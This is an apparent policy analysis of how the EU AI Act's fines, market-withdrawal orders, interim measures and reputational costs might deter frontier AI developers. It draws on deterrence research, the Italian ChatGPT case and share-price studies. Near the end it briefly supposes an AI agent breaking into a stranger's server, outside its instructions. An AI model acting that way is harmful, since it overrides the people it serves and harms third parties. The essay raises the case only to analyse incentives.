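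Providers also have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. This extension should matter less over time because labs replace their models quickly. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5 five days after the cut-off. But the Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. A provider could therefore claim the later deadline for a recent release if it was built on a model that was on the market before the cut-off.

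**American pressure.** President Trump has repeatedly threatened tariffs over the EU's digital rules, including after the fines on Google in July 2026. Some evidence suggests that trade politics affects the timing of fines. Reuters reported in September 2025 that the Commission had postponed its advertising-technology fine on Google after the EU's trade commissioner objected, while the EU was waiting for Washington to cut tariffs on European cars. The Commission imposed the fine a few days later and has since fined X and fined Google again, so the threats have not stopped it from fining American companies. They may have made some fines smaller or prevented others, but outsiders cannot tell.

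AI could give Washington more leverage than search or social media does. Boursorama reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency had to negotiate for months before it could test Mythos, an Anthropic model that the American government had restricted from distribution outside the United States. A European official told AFP that this could happen again. If an American order prevents a lab from giving the AI Office access, the Commission will struggle to call the refusal negligent. Uuk says EU officials hoped for easier talks with Washington after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. However, the president still sets most trade policy.

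A fine requires several things to happen in succession, so p is the product of their separate chances. The figures below are invented to show how quickly the product shrinks. They apply to the same hypothetical developer, whose maximum fine has a present value of $395 million.

| | No training-data summary | Superficial safety evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Office finds out | 90% | 20% |
| It opens a case | 50% | 50% |
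| It proves fault and imposes a fine | 70% | 40% |
| The fine survives an appeal | 95% | 80% |
| Chance of paying (p) | 30% | 3% |
| Expected cost of the maximum fine | $118 million | $13 million |

The worked example's 20% may therefore be too low for a missing document, and it is probably much too high for a superficial evaluation.

### Whether certainty deters more than severity

In the simple condition, doubling the chance of a fine has the same effect as doubling the fine. Research on crime suggests that the chance matters more. *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, concludes that the evidence for a deterrent effect is much more consistent for the certainty of punishment than for its severity. Studies find that extra police in high-crime areas reduce offending there, whereas making long prison sentences even longer deters little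 additional crime.

Nagin notes that the evidence on certainty mostly concerns the chance of getting caught, with less on the chance that someone who has been caught is then punished. For AI companies, this suggests focusing on inspections and tests. But his reviews mainly cover individuals who commit ordinary crimes, often on impulse and with a poor idea of the risks. A company with a legal department should be better at weighing a large fine that is years away, so severity may matter more to it than to a burglar.

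He and Greg Pogarsky also studied delay, in a 2001 survey that asked students whether they would drive home after drinking. The students' answers depended on the likelihood and severity of the punishment but not noticeably on how soon it would come. This suggests that delay may weaken deterrence less than a 15% discount rate implies, although students imagining a drive home are in a very different position from a finance director valuing a payment.

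Evidence on companies is more relevant but weaker. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Sally Simpson, Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of published and unpublished studies of what deters corporate crime. It compared the effects on companies and individuals of new laws, punishments, regulatory measures such as inspections, and combinations of these. Most measures, including punishment, had little or no reliable effect on their own. The most promising results came from combining several measures, and from regular inspections that included education or some cooperation with the industry.

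The review cannot show that fines don't work. Few studies were experiments, and some categories contained only a handful of results. The studies also defined corporate crime in different ways. Regulators tend to inspect and fine the worst companies most often, which can make enforcement look useless even when it helps. None of the studies covered anything like a frontier developer, which could gain billions from a single breach.

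Evidence from pollution fines is more encouraging. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward (2005) studied American pulp and paper mills' compliance with water pollution limits. In the year after a regulator fined one mill, violations across the state fell by about two-thirds. Almost all of this effect came from the regulator's reputation, since mills that had not been fined improved nearly as much as the one that had. Warnings and other non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect. However, the mills had numerical limits and reported their discharges every month, so they knew exactly what would get them fined. An AI lab would learn much less from seeing a rival fined for inadequate mitigation.

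### Dialogue first or early fines

The Commission intends to start with talks, and an official told Soares that the AI Office would keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers. This approach makes sense when the office has few staff and the duties are vague. The labs know far more about their models than the officials do, and a lab that expects a fine will have its lawyers write its answers. A request for information can also bring results without a fine. The Commission told AFP that several providers had already done what it asked, though it did not name them. If the Commission imposed a fine early and lost in court, every provider would learn that the duty it had tried to enforce was weaker than it looked.

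Before August, SaferAI, a research organisation that studies AI risk, and other groups wrote to the Commission to ask for firmer enforcement, arguing that the credibility of the whole system "depends on penalties being used in appropriate circumstances". Chloé Touzet, SaferAI's policy lead, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. She wanted the AI Office to focus on the few companies with the most capable models and not wait for a major accident. In November, other groups and researchers sent EU leaders an open letter asking the Commission to follow its requests with the remaining steps, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

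The research supports parts of both positions. Simpson and Schell-Busey's results favour a mixture of cooperation and punishment, which is roughly what the Commission says it plans. But companies cooperate partly because they fear what will happen if they don't, and the mills in Shimshack and Ward's study responded to fines but not to warnings. If the first cases all lead only to further questions, a lab will reasonably lower its estimate of the chance of being fined.

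The Commission could fine a clear breach early while it continues to discuss the harder duties. For example, it can check its own records to see whether a company still refuses to publish a training-data summary or has failed to report an incident clearly covered by the Act. Such a fine would be small and likely to survive a court challenge. It would do little to change what a lab gains by releasing a model early, but it would give other labs a reason to report their accidents before the press does.

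## Orders to restrict or withdraw a model

As well as fining a provider, the Commission can use Article 93 of the AI Act to require it to restrict a model in the EU, withdraw it from sale or recall it. The cost of such an order is part of L, the term in the deterrence condition for a company's losses besides the fine. The law sets no limit on that cost, and a fast-growing lab could lose more than its maximum fine in little over a week. But the Commission has not yet announced an order against any model, and it has only weak means of punishing a provider that ignores one.

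### The steps of Article 93

According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, informal talks are the AI Office's "first tool of choice", and the office may use its formal powers when talks are not sufficient.

The European Commission's *Article 93* sets out the formal steps. Before the Commission requests a measure, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. A provider whose model has systemic risk can use the dialogue to offer commitments to reduce that risk. The Commission may then make the commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

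If the dialogue fails, or the AI Office decides to skip it, the Commission can request three kinds of measure:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the duty of providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there;
- steps to mitigate a risk, if the AI Office's own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level;
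- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model.

The first item leaves out Article 55, which contains the systemic-risk duties, so the Commission can't use that item to make a provider run a better evaluation or report an incident. It can instead fine the provider for breaching those duties, or evaluate the model itself under *Article 92* and then require mitigation. Such an evaluation takes time and skilled staff, and the AI Office lacks both.

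The only condition for ordering restriction, withdrawal or recall is the general one that a measure must be "necessary and appropriate". In theory the Commission could go straight to withdrawal, but in practice it would have to persuade a court that a milder measure, such as a filter on dangerous requests, would not be enough. This would be hard without an evaluation.

A market order has a clear legal advantage over a fine because Article 93 does not require intent or negligence. If a careful lab releases a model that turns out to be dangerous, the Commission can't fine the lab for the release but can still take the model off the market. This matters most for the duty to mitigate risk, where fault is hardest to prove.

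Binding commitments are hard to enforce because Article 101 does not list breaking one as a ground for a fine. It allows a fine for failing to comply with a measure requested under Article 93, but mentions commitments only as a factor in setting the amount. The European Commission can reopen a case under its procedural regulation if the provider breaks its commitments, the measures prove ineffective or the model's systemic risk changes significantly. The Commission would probably also argue that breaking a commitment counts as failing to comply with a measure. For AI systems, as distinct from models, lawmakers listed broken commitments among the grounds for a fine in 2026.

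### Stopping a model before a case opens

Under Article 5(3) of the same procedural regulation, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It must show that the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It must also make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the initial evidence points to a breach, even if it is not yet proven.

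The Commission could probably meet both parts of the test with a lab's own safety report alone if the report showed that a model about to be released could give serious help with biological weapons and had no working safeguards. It would have much more trouble if the lab had tested superficially and found nothing, because the Commission would have no evidence of either danger or a breach. The Act also doesn't require approval before a release, so the Commission may have very little time to act.

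The Commission may not have had the power to adopt this provision. The Digital Services Act and EU competition law both grant interim powers in the legislation itself. The AI Act grants none for models, and the Commission wrote this one into an implementing regulation, citing Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the Act, which let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and fining proceedings. A provider whose launch was blocked could argue that the Parliament and the Council never gave the Commission power to block it. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it keep models off the market and that an interim measure only does so sooner. No court has considered either argument.

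An appeal wouldn't automatically suspend the order. The provider would have to ask the EU courts for a suspension and show, among other things, that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. Judges rarely accept lost sales as irreparable, since money can make up for them. A lab might do better by arguing that it would permanently lose its position to a rival. A company appealing a fine, by contrast, can give a bank guarantee instead of paying until the appeal is over.

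The Commission has rarely used interim measures. In October 2019 it ordered the chip maker Broadcom to stop applying certain contract terms. This was its first interim order in a competition case in 18 years. Even this urgent order came almost four months after the Commission opened the case.

The threat of an order alone can work much faster. In April 2024 the Commission opened a case under the Digital Services Act against TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users for watching videos, and said it intended to suspend the rewards in the EU. TikTok suspended them itself two days later. In August the Commission accepted TikTok's binding commitment to withdraw the programme permanently. But TikTok gave up very little, because the rewards were a new feature available in only two EU countries. A lab asked to hold back its flagship model would have much more reason to fight.

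### What losing the EU market costs

A simple formula compares a market order with the maximum fine. Let T be the provider's annual turnover, s the share of it that comes from the EU, and m the margin, meaning the part of each euro of EU sales that the company loses after allowing for the costs it saves. A year without the EU market costs s × m × T, and the maximum fine is 0.03 × T. The two are equal after

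t = 0.03 / (s × m) years

T cancels out, so the result doesn't depend on the company's size. With s = 20% and m = 50%, t is 0.3 years, or about 110 days.

A fifth is a reasonable guess for s, though it may be somewhat high. The EU produces roughly a sixth of world economic output. Meta said advertising in the European Economic Area and Switzerland brought in 16% of its turnover in 2024. Alphabet earned about 29% of its 2024 turnover in Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined, so its EU share must be lower.

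Anthropic's accounts give some idea of m. Citing Bloomberg, thezvi reports an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the third quarter of 2026, although the company made an operating loss before the adjustments. The 11% figure is too low for the formula because it deducts research and other costs that Anthropic would still have to pay without its EU customers. Deducting only compute and infrastructure costs gives a margin of about 45% for the first half of the year. The table shows how many days without the EU market would cost as much as a 3% fine.

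| EU share of turnover | Margin of 11% | Margin of 45% | Margin of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 995 days | 243 days | 110 days |
| 16% | 622 days | 152 days | 68 days |
| 20% | 498 days | 122 days | 55 days |
| 29% | 343 days | 84 days | 38 days |

The last column applies to a lab that has committed to pay for its computing power and can't find another use for it. Such a lab saves nothing when EU customers leave, so it loses the full value of their sales. But a lab with more customers than it can serve can use the same chips for customers elsewhere, so an order costs it very little. During a shortage of computing power, a market order could therefore be a weaker threat than the table suggests.

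When a company's sales are rising steeply, the cost of an order exceeds the maximum fine much sooner, because the company loses current sales while the cap on the fine depends on last year's. Anthropic was selling about $184 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. If a fifth of that came from the EU at a 45% margin, an order would cost it about $16.6 million a day, and the total would exceed its 2026 cap of $138 million in just over eight days. Exceeding the likely 2027 cap of $1.5 billion would take about 90 days.

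The gap is even wider for fines that have actually been imposed. Those under the Digital Markets Act have reached 0.15% of turnover. Using the original figures of 20% and 50%, losing the EU market would cost a developer that much in five and a half days.

For the hypothetical developer with $20 billion in turnover, a one-year order would cost about $2 billion on the same assumptions. In the worked example, with a 20% chance of a sanction, other losses had to reach about $2.1 billion to deter a breach worth $500 million. An order lasting a little over a year would be enough if every Commission fine came with one. If only one fine in ten came with a one-year order, the expected value of L would be $200 million, and the total expected cost of a breach would rise from $79 million to only about $119 million.

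The formula needs a different s for a large group, because an order against Gemini would not stop Google from selling advertising in Europe. Suppose the order cost Alphabet 1% of its turnover. At a 50% margin, it would lose about $2 billion in profit a year. That loss would take six years to equal the maximum fine of $12.1 billion, but only about 110 days to equal a fine of 0.15% of turnover. The loss could be larger if Google also had to remove Gemini from its search engine. So for a large group, the maximum fine may be the greater threat in theory, but an order could still cost far more than the fine the group should expect.

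### Daily penalties and defiance

These figures apply only if the company obeys. A provider that kept selling the model would keep its EU profits and face a fine of up to 3% of turnover for failing to comply with the measure. With s = 20% and m = 50%, its EU profits equal 10% of turnover a year, so they would exceed the maximum fine after about 110 days. The Commission could repeat its request and fine the provider again, but it would have to impose the maximum more than three times a year to take away the whole profit, and its fastest recent cases took 13 months.

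EU law usually responds to disobedience by charging a company for each day it continues. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added Article 75c to the AI Act, which lets the AI Office impose periodic penalty payments on a company that refuses an inspection, ignores a formal request for information, breaks binding commitments or fails to take corrective action.

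The maximum daily penalty is "5 % of the average daily income or worldwide annual turnover". The sensible reading is 5% of average daily turnover, as in the EU's other digital laws. Read literally, the phrase could also mean 5% of a whole year's turnover every day, but nobody can have intended that. On the sensible reading, a company with $20 billion in annual turnover would pay up to about $2.7 million a day. For any company to which the percentages apply, 219 days of maximum penalties would equal a fine of 3% of annual turnover.

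But Article 75c covers AI systems, such as a chatbot built on the company's own model, and systems that are part of very large online platforms. It doesn't cover the models themselves, so it applies to ChatGPT but not to the model that OpenAI sells to other businesses for use in their own products. The Act's systemic-risk duties, which address dangerous capabilities, apply to models, so the AI Office's power to impose daily penalties is clearest where those duties don't apply.

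Article 101 is the only possible legal basis for periodic penalty payments concerning models. The version published by the European Commission lists factors for fixing "the fine or periodic penalty payment" but has no provision on whether, when or at what rate the Commission may impose such a payment. The procedural regulation also sets limitation periods for periodic penalty payments, but a procedural rule can't create a penalty that the Act doesn't contain. The most likely explanation is careless drafting. A provider would have a good chance of defeating a periodic penalty payment in court, because lawmakers have to state penalties clearly, as they did in Article 75c.

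Even at the maximum rate, a daily penalty might not be enough to enforce a withdrawal. The developer with $20 billion in turnover would make a profit of about $5.5 million a day in the EU and pay $2.7 million a day in penalties, so it would still gain by defying the order. The penalty exceeds the profit only if s × m is below 5%, for example with a 20% share and an 11% margin. The same penalty is more than enough to enforce orders that cost less to follow. A company that would have to spend $50 million on better safeguards would owe more than that in penalties after 19 days.

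Microsoft's dispute with the European Commission shows that a rich company may resist an order even when the penalties exceed the original fine. In March 2004 the Commission fined Microsoft €497 million and ordered it to share technical information with rivals. Microsoft did not fully comply until October 2007. Its daily penalties for the delay totalled about €1.14 billion after a court reduced them.

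An AI company would have other reasons to obey a withdrawal order. Business customers would not want to build products on a model that the Commission had ordered off the market, and many would stop buying it even if the provider kept offering it. The Commission can also collect unpaid fines from the company's assets in Europe. For AI systems, the AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority, which include asking internet companies to block access when nothing else will remove a serious risk. A large lab is therefore unlikely to defy an order openly, and more likely to comply partially and dispute the rest, as Apple and Meta have done under the Digital Markets Act.

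### Italy and ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, is the only European regulator to have both restricted a leading AI product and fined its developer. It acted under the General Data Protection Regulation.

On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, as PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) recounts. Ten days later the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy. On 11 April the Garante published its conditions for lifting the order, most due by the end of the month.

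ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, 29 days after the order. OpenAI had published more information about how it used personal data, added a form for objecting to the use of data in training, and started asking Italian users to confirm their age.

The fine took much longer. The Garante adopted it in November 2024 and announced it that December, 21 months after the restriction. It fined OpenAI €15 million for training ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis and failing to inform users properly, among other breaches. According to Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces 15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025), the Garante also told OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

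OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed. The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains that the court ruled only on jurisdiction and did not examine the alleged infringements. OpenAI had set up its European headquarters in Ireland during the investigation, and under the privacy law the authority in a company's home country normally leads the case. The annulment also cancelled the information campaign, as PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) reports. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the decision as the only final one of its kind on generative AI in Europe, so no such decision remains in force.

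The restriction therefore changed the product in a month, while the fine took nearly two years to arrive and brought in nothing. Lost sales can't explain the difference. OpenAI said the fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the relevant period, which implies revenue of about €750,000. Four weeks without Italy can hardly have cost it more than that. By the break-even formula, the restriction should have been by far the weaker threat.

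OpenAI probably cared more about the rest of Europe. Other authorities were considering whether to follow Italy, and in April 2023 Europe's data protection authorities set up a joint task force on ChatGPT, so the dispute could have spread across Europe. An order under the AI Act could cover the whole EU market from the start.

The changes were also easy to make. Italy did not ask OpenAI to retrain its model or delay the next one, and a company will readily add a form and an age question to get back into a large market. Italy's experience supports using orders to enforce duties of this kind, but it is little evidence of whether a lab would give up a three-month lead to comply with one.

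The case is also not a fair comparison between the restriction and the fine. The Garante imposed the fine after OpenAI had made its changes, so the fine could not have caused them. When it issued the restriction, the Garante also threatened a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover if OpenAI didn't respond, and that threat may have contributed to the quick result. The fine failed for a reason that should not recur under the AI Act, because the Commission has exclusive competence over general-purpose models and no national authority can claim the case.

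Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January 2026 because people were using it to make sexualised images of others without their consent. Both restored access within about a month, after X tightened its safeguards. Regulators elsewhere were investigating at the same time, so the blocks may not fully explain why X made the changes.

### Whether the threat is credible

An order to restrict or withdraw a model deters a lab only if the lab thinks the Commission might issue one. The lab may doubt this partly because European companies and public services increasingly depend on these models. An order would hurt people who have done nothing wrong, and officials would be under pressure to reverse it within days.

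*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, 2023) provides some evidence of how much a restriction harms users. It compares the output of programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy and other European countries around the time of the ChatGPT restriction. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Italians also used tools to bypass the block more. This suggests that users adapt quickly, but ChatGPT was only four months old at the time, and few businesses had built it into their own products.

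The Commission can reduce the damage by choosing a narrower order. It could keep a new model off the market while leaving its predecessor available, require the provider to disable one dangerous function, or give existing customers time to move to another model. If rival models are nearly as good, customers lose little while the provider loses their business. An order against an unreleased model is the easiest to defend, since nobody depends on it yet. Withdrawing a model that thousands of companies already use would be much harder.

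American retaliation is a more serious obstacle. Washington has threatened tariffs over fines of a few hundred million euros, and keeping a leading American model out of Europe would be a much greater provocation. The Commission can reply that its rules apply equally to Mistral, and that the American government has itself restricted where Anthropic may distribute Mythos. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus already lists government action as a business risk that could cause lost revenue and disruption.

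These replies might persuade a court but would not necessarily restrain a president. The Commission would probably risk an order only over a danger it could document clearly, preferably one American officials also recognised. So a lab could reasonably conclude that a debatable failure to mitigate a risk would never lead to withdrawal.

Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Commission can order a developer to stop offering such a model, but it can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded, so a recall would have little practical effect.

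In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, restricted the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek after the company claimed that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but the model's weights remained freely available, so companies could still run the model on their own computers.

An order can be effective against an open-weight model only before its release, so the interim power is especially important for these models, and its doubtful legal basis is more troubling. After release, a fine is the better threat because it doesn't depend on getting the copies back. But the fine may be capped at only €15 million if the developer gives the model away and sells little else. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their most capable models private, so an order could still cut off access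 to those models after release.

A lab that can't sell a model in Europe can still use it internally in California, and that use may be worth more to it than the lost sales. According to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's own code in September 2026. thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that the company's core plan is to use its models to build better ones, which a market order would not prevent.

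Orders to restrict, withdraw or recall a model apply only to the EU market. The Commission's best response would be to require mitigation, which Article 93 doesn't limit to the market. It might, for example, ask for tighter controls on what a model can do inside the company. But this requires an evaluation, and the lab could dispute whether the Act applies to a model it has never sold in the EU. The recitals exclude models used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A lab that uses an unreleased model to write the code for its commercial products would arguably fall outside that exclusion.

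Developers can also threaten to leave a market themselves. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would try to comply with the AI Act but would cease operating in the EU if it could not. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. Meta had earlier told investors that it might be unable to offer Facebook and Instagram in Europe if it could not transfer data to the United States, but both are still available there.

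If the developer with $20 billion in turnover left, it would give up $2 billion a year in profit to avoid a fine of at most $600 million. Leaving would make sense only if complying with the Act cost more than $2 billion a year, perhaps because it slowed down releases worldwide. The cheap duties cost far less than that, so a developer that threatens to leave over them is bluffing.

Companies withhold individual products from a market much more often than they leave it. Meta launched its social network Threads in the United States and Britain in July 2023 but not in the EU until that December. Apple kept its Apple Intelligence features off European iPhones for months in a dispute over the Digital Markets Act. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models excluded companies based in the EU. Withholding a product costs far less than leaving, because the company keeps selling its other products.

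The Commission can accept some delays. A lab that holds back a model in Europe until it has met the safety duties is doing roughly what the Act requires, though European customers get the model later. Most of the delays above ended within a year, which suggests that the companies cared more about European sales than about protesting the rules.

But a staggered launch also limits what a market order can deter. A lab in a close race can release its model elsewhere on the planned date and bring it to the EU three months later. If a fifth of its sales are in the EU, it keeps the other four-fifths, along with any lead over its rivals. In the earlier hypothetical, a month's head start was worth $5 billion to Anthropic because it improved the company's long-term position. Losing the EU market for a year would cost Anthropic about $6 billion at its third-quarter sales rate, assuming the EU accounts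 for 20% of sales and the margin is 45%. The certain loss of that market for a year would outweigh the gain from the head start, but a one-in-five chance of losing it would not. A three-month delay would cost at most $1.5 billion.

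## Reputation, investors, customers and staff

A market order is only one part of L, the losses that a finding of breach causes besides the fine. The developer may also lose customers and researchers, pay more for capital, and face claims from people it has injured. The law doesn't cap any of these losses. Studies of other industries suggest that they can be many times the fine, but mainly when the company has harmed its own customers or investors.

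### How a finding can cost more than the fine

Losing even a few customers can cost a lab as much as the maximum fine. OpenAI's sales are now running at about $40 billion a year, so losing 1% of them to a rival for a year would cost it $400 million, slightly more than its 2026 cap. Business customers have a particular reason to leave, because many build their own products on a lab's model and need the lab's documentation to meet their own duties under the AI Act.

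Capital matters because the labs have promised to spend so much. If a lab borrows $100 billion for data centres, each extra tenth of a percentage point of interest costs it $100 million a year. Lenders might well charge that much more if they thought a regulator could restrict the lab's main product.

Frontier labs also compete for a small number of researchers who can easily find another job. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024, complaining that the company had put products ahead of safety, and joined Anthropic within weeks. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a petition against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and Google did not renew it.

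But staff don't always push for caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, almost all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he came back. Many of them held stakes in the company that they would soon be able to sell. If a regulator found that a lab had broken the rules, some of its staff might blame the managers and others might blame the regulator.

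An official finding may make it easier for injured people to sue. For software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, new EU product-liability rules require courts to presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage in question. A Commission decision could help show this, although no court has yet decided whether the AI Act's duties for models count as such requirements.

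### Measuring lost reputation

Economists estimate reputational losses from share prices. If investors expect a company to lose customers or pay more for capital, they immediately pay less for its shares. The fall in price when the news breaks is an estimate of the total expected loss. Economists subtract the fine and other legal payments, and call the rest the reputational loss.

Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, had unusually clean data for measuring reputational damage. During the period they studied, Britain's Financial Services Authority and the London Stock Exchange normally kept investigations secret until they ended, so investors learned of the misconduct and the penalty on the same day. They began with 341 enforcement cases from 2001 to early 2011, of which 83 concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries. Excluding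 cases where the news had leaked, the compensation was unclear or something else might have moved the share price left 40.

For each company, they used the preceding 260 trading days to estimate how its shares normally moved with the market. They then calculated, for the three days around the announcement,

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

where β measures how strongly the shares follow the market and α is their average drift. Suppose α is zero, β is 1.2 and the market rises by 0.5%. The shares should rise by 0.6%. If they fall by 1% instead, the abnormal return is −1.6%.

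The average abnormal return was −1.68%. Fines averaged 0.15% of a company's value and compensation 0.12%, which leaves a reputational loss of 1.41%. That loss is about nine times the fine, the study's best-known result, but only about five times the fine and compensation combined. Both ratios are large for penalties that many people thought trivial. Armour and colleagues cite a 2009 article in The Times that compared the penalties to a quarterly phone bill.

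However, Armour and colleagues found no reliable relation between the size of the payment and the reputational loss, so it would be a mistake to estimate the reputational loss from an AI Act fine by multiplying the fine by nine. Nor is there reason to expect that doubling a fine would double the damage to reputation. The average is also imprecise. When they added back most of the cases they had excluded, bringing the sample to 80, the average fall shrank to 0.92% and was statistically significant in only one of their two tests.

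Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied American companies that had misreported their finances. They collected all 585 enforcement actions that the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Justice Department began for this offence between 1978 and 2002, and had enough data for a full calculation on 384 companies. News of an American case comes out in stages, so they added up the abnormal returns on each day with a relevant announcement.

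Besides legal payments, Karpoff and his co-authors had to subtract the part of the fall in share price that corrected earlier overstatement. If a company has exaggerated its assets, its share price is too high and will fall when the truth comes out, even if nobody trusts the company any less. Suppose investors value a company at 1.5 times its assets of $100, or $150. If its managers overstate the assets by $10, its value rises to $165, and the later fall of $15 corrects the error. The researchers estimated this correction from the assets that companies wrote off during the enforcement period.

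Together the 384 companies lost $152.5 billion in value. Fines account for about 3% of the loss, settlements with investors for nearly 6%, and the correction for about 25%. The remaining $101.5 billion, or two-thirds, is the reputational loss, about 7.5 times the fines and settlements combined. The settlements cost $8.6 billion and the fines $5 billion, so investors who bring claims after a regulator acts can cost a company more than the regulator does.

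In this study, "reputation" means any part of the loss that the other terms don't explain, including managers' time and lawyers' fees. According to the study's check on legal fees, reputation would still account for more than half the loss even if legal defence had cost as much as all the fines and settlements.

About half of the 384 companies failed or left the stock market while their cases were under way, so they are a doubtful guide to a lab with tens of billions of dollars in cash. But reputation accounted for an even larger share of the loss, 73%, among the companies that survived. Companies that spent money on research and development also tended to lose more, perhaps because their customers and suppliers have to take more on trust. If so, an AI lab should be quite exposed to such losses.

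### Harm to customers and harm to outsiders

Pollution usually harms people who have no dealings with the polluter. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, so little of the loss came from damage to their reputation.

According to a summary published under the same title by the asset manager Mirova, the paper covers 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. It compares the share-price reaction over two days with the penalties, which could be found for 148 of the violations. Shares fell by 1.69% on average when the first report was of an allegation. Excluding cases first reported at settlement, about a fifth of the loss remained after subtracting legal costs, and this remainder was not statistically distinguishable from zero.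 The loss rose with the eventual fine but was not linked to the cost of the clean-up or the type of harm.

In 26 of the British cases, the company had wronged its own customers or investors, for example by selling unsuitable mortgage products. In the other 14, it had harmed outsiders, for example by failing to guard against money laundering. The two groups can therefore be compared within a single study. The table compares the results with those of the two American studies.

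| Misconduct | Who suffers | Cases analysed | Reputational share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| False accounts (US) | Investors | 384 | 67% |
| Breaches of UK financial rules | Customers or investors | 26 | 88% |
| Breaches of UK financial rules | Outsiders | 14 | None; shares rose by 0.24% |
| Environmental violations | Mostly outsiders | 478, of which 148 with known penalties | About 20%, indistinguishable from zero |

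Smaller fines don't explain the gap within the British study, since companies that had harmed outsiders paid fines of 0.19% of their value, compared with 0.13% for the others. Fourteen cases are very few, but the likely explanation is that customers have a reason to leave a bank that they learn cheats its customers, whereas a bank's carelessness about a dictator's money doesn't change the current account they get.

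Shareholders may have come to take environmental harm more seriously since then, as Flammer (2013) suggests. She notes that Exxon's shares fell only from $44.50 to $41.75 after its 1989 oil spill and recovered by June, whereas investors reacted much more strongly to BP's spill in 2010. But BP's spill was larger and eventually cost the company more than $60 billion, so investors could have sold purely because they expected a huge bill.

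Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019) provide better evidence in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, which repeats the pollution study with more recent data. They found smaller falls in share prices and, again, no significant reputational loss on average.

Data-protection fines are a closer comparison for AI companies. In *The impact of GDPR infringement fines on the market value of firms*, Ford and colleagues (2023) report that share prices fell by about 1% on average in the days after a fine, and that the lost value was usually far greater than the fine. The estimate is uncertain because the sample is small and large companies' shares often move by 1% for no obvious reason. It is still consistent with the other studies, since the people whose data a company mishandles are often its customers.

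There is no comparable body of evidence on AI incidents. The best-known market reaction came in February 2023, when Alphabet lost about $100 billion in value in a day after an advertisement showed its chatbot Bard giving a wrong answer. Microsoft had presented a rival product the day before, so the error can't explain the whole fall. Since nobody had been hurt, investors were evidently worried that Google's product was behind.

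### What this means for risks to the public

Most of the systemic risks in the AI Act would mainly harm outsiders. If a terrorist uses a model to develop a weapon, few of the victims will be customers of the model's developer. If the older studies are a good guide, a developer that neglects such a risk has little to fear from its customers and investors beyond the legal bill.

Applying the British percentages to Anthropic shows how much the reputational loss depends on who is harmed. The average loss when companies had wronged customers or investors was 2.31%, which at a valuation of $1.5 trillion would be about $35 billion, or roughly 250 times Anthropic's 2026 fine cap. The corresponding estimate for harm to outsiders is zero. The $35 billion figure is probably too high, because Armour and colleagues found proportionally smaller losses at larger companies, but even a tenth of it would be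 25 times the cap.

A VoxEU column on the British study concludes that penalties should be much higher when the victims are outsiders, because reputational damage doesn't add to the penalty in those cases. Article 101 doesn't distinguish between types of victim. The Commission could count harm to the public towards the gravity of an infringement and set a higher fine within the cap, but for the largest dangers the fine has to deter developers almost on its own.

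An AI accident that harms only outsiders can still drive away customers if it suggests that the model is unreliable. If an AI agent breaks into a stranger's server, a business that was about to give it access to payroll has reason to worry that it may not stay within its instructions. Pollution is less likely to put customers off in this way, because a paper mill that poisons a river may still make good paper.

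Reputation should give a lab more reason to prevent loss of control than to prevent misuse, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. A model that helps a criminal is doing what that user asked, so other customers have no reason to think it will serve them badly. Some may even prefer a model that refuses fewer requests.

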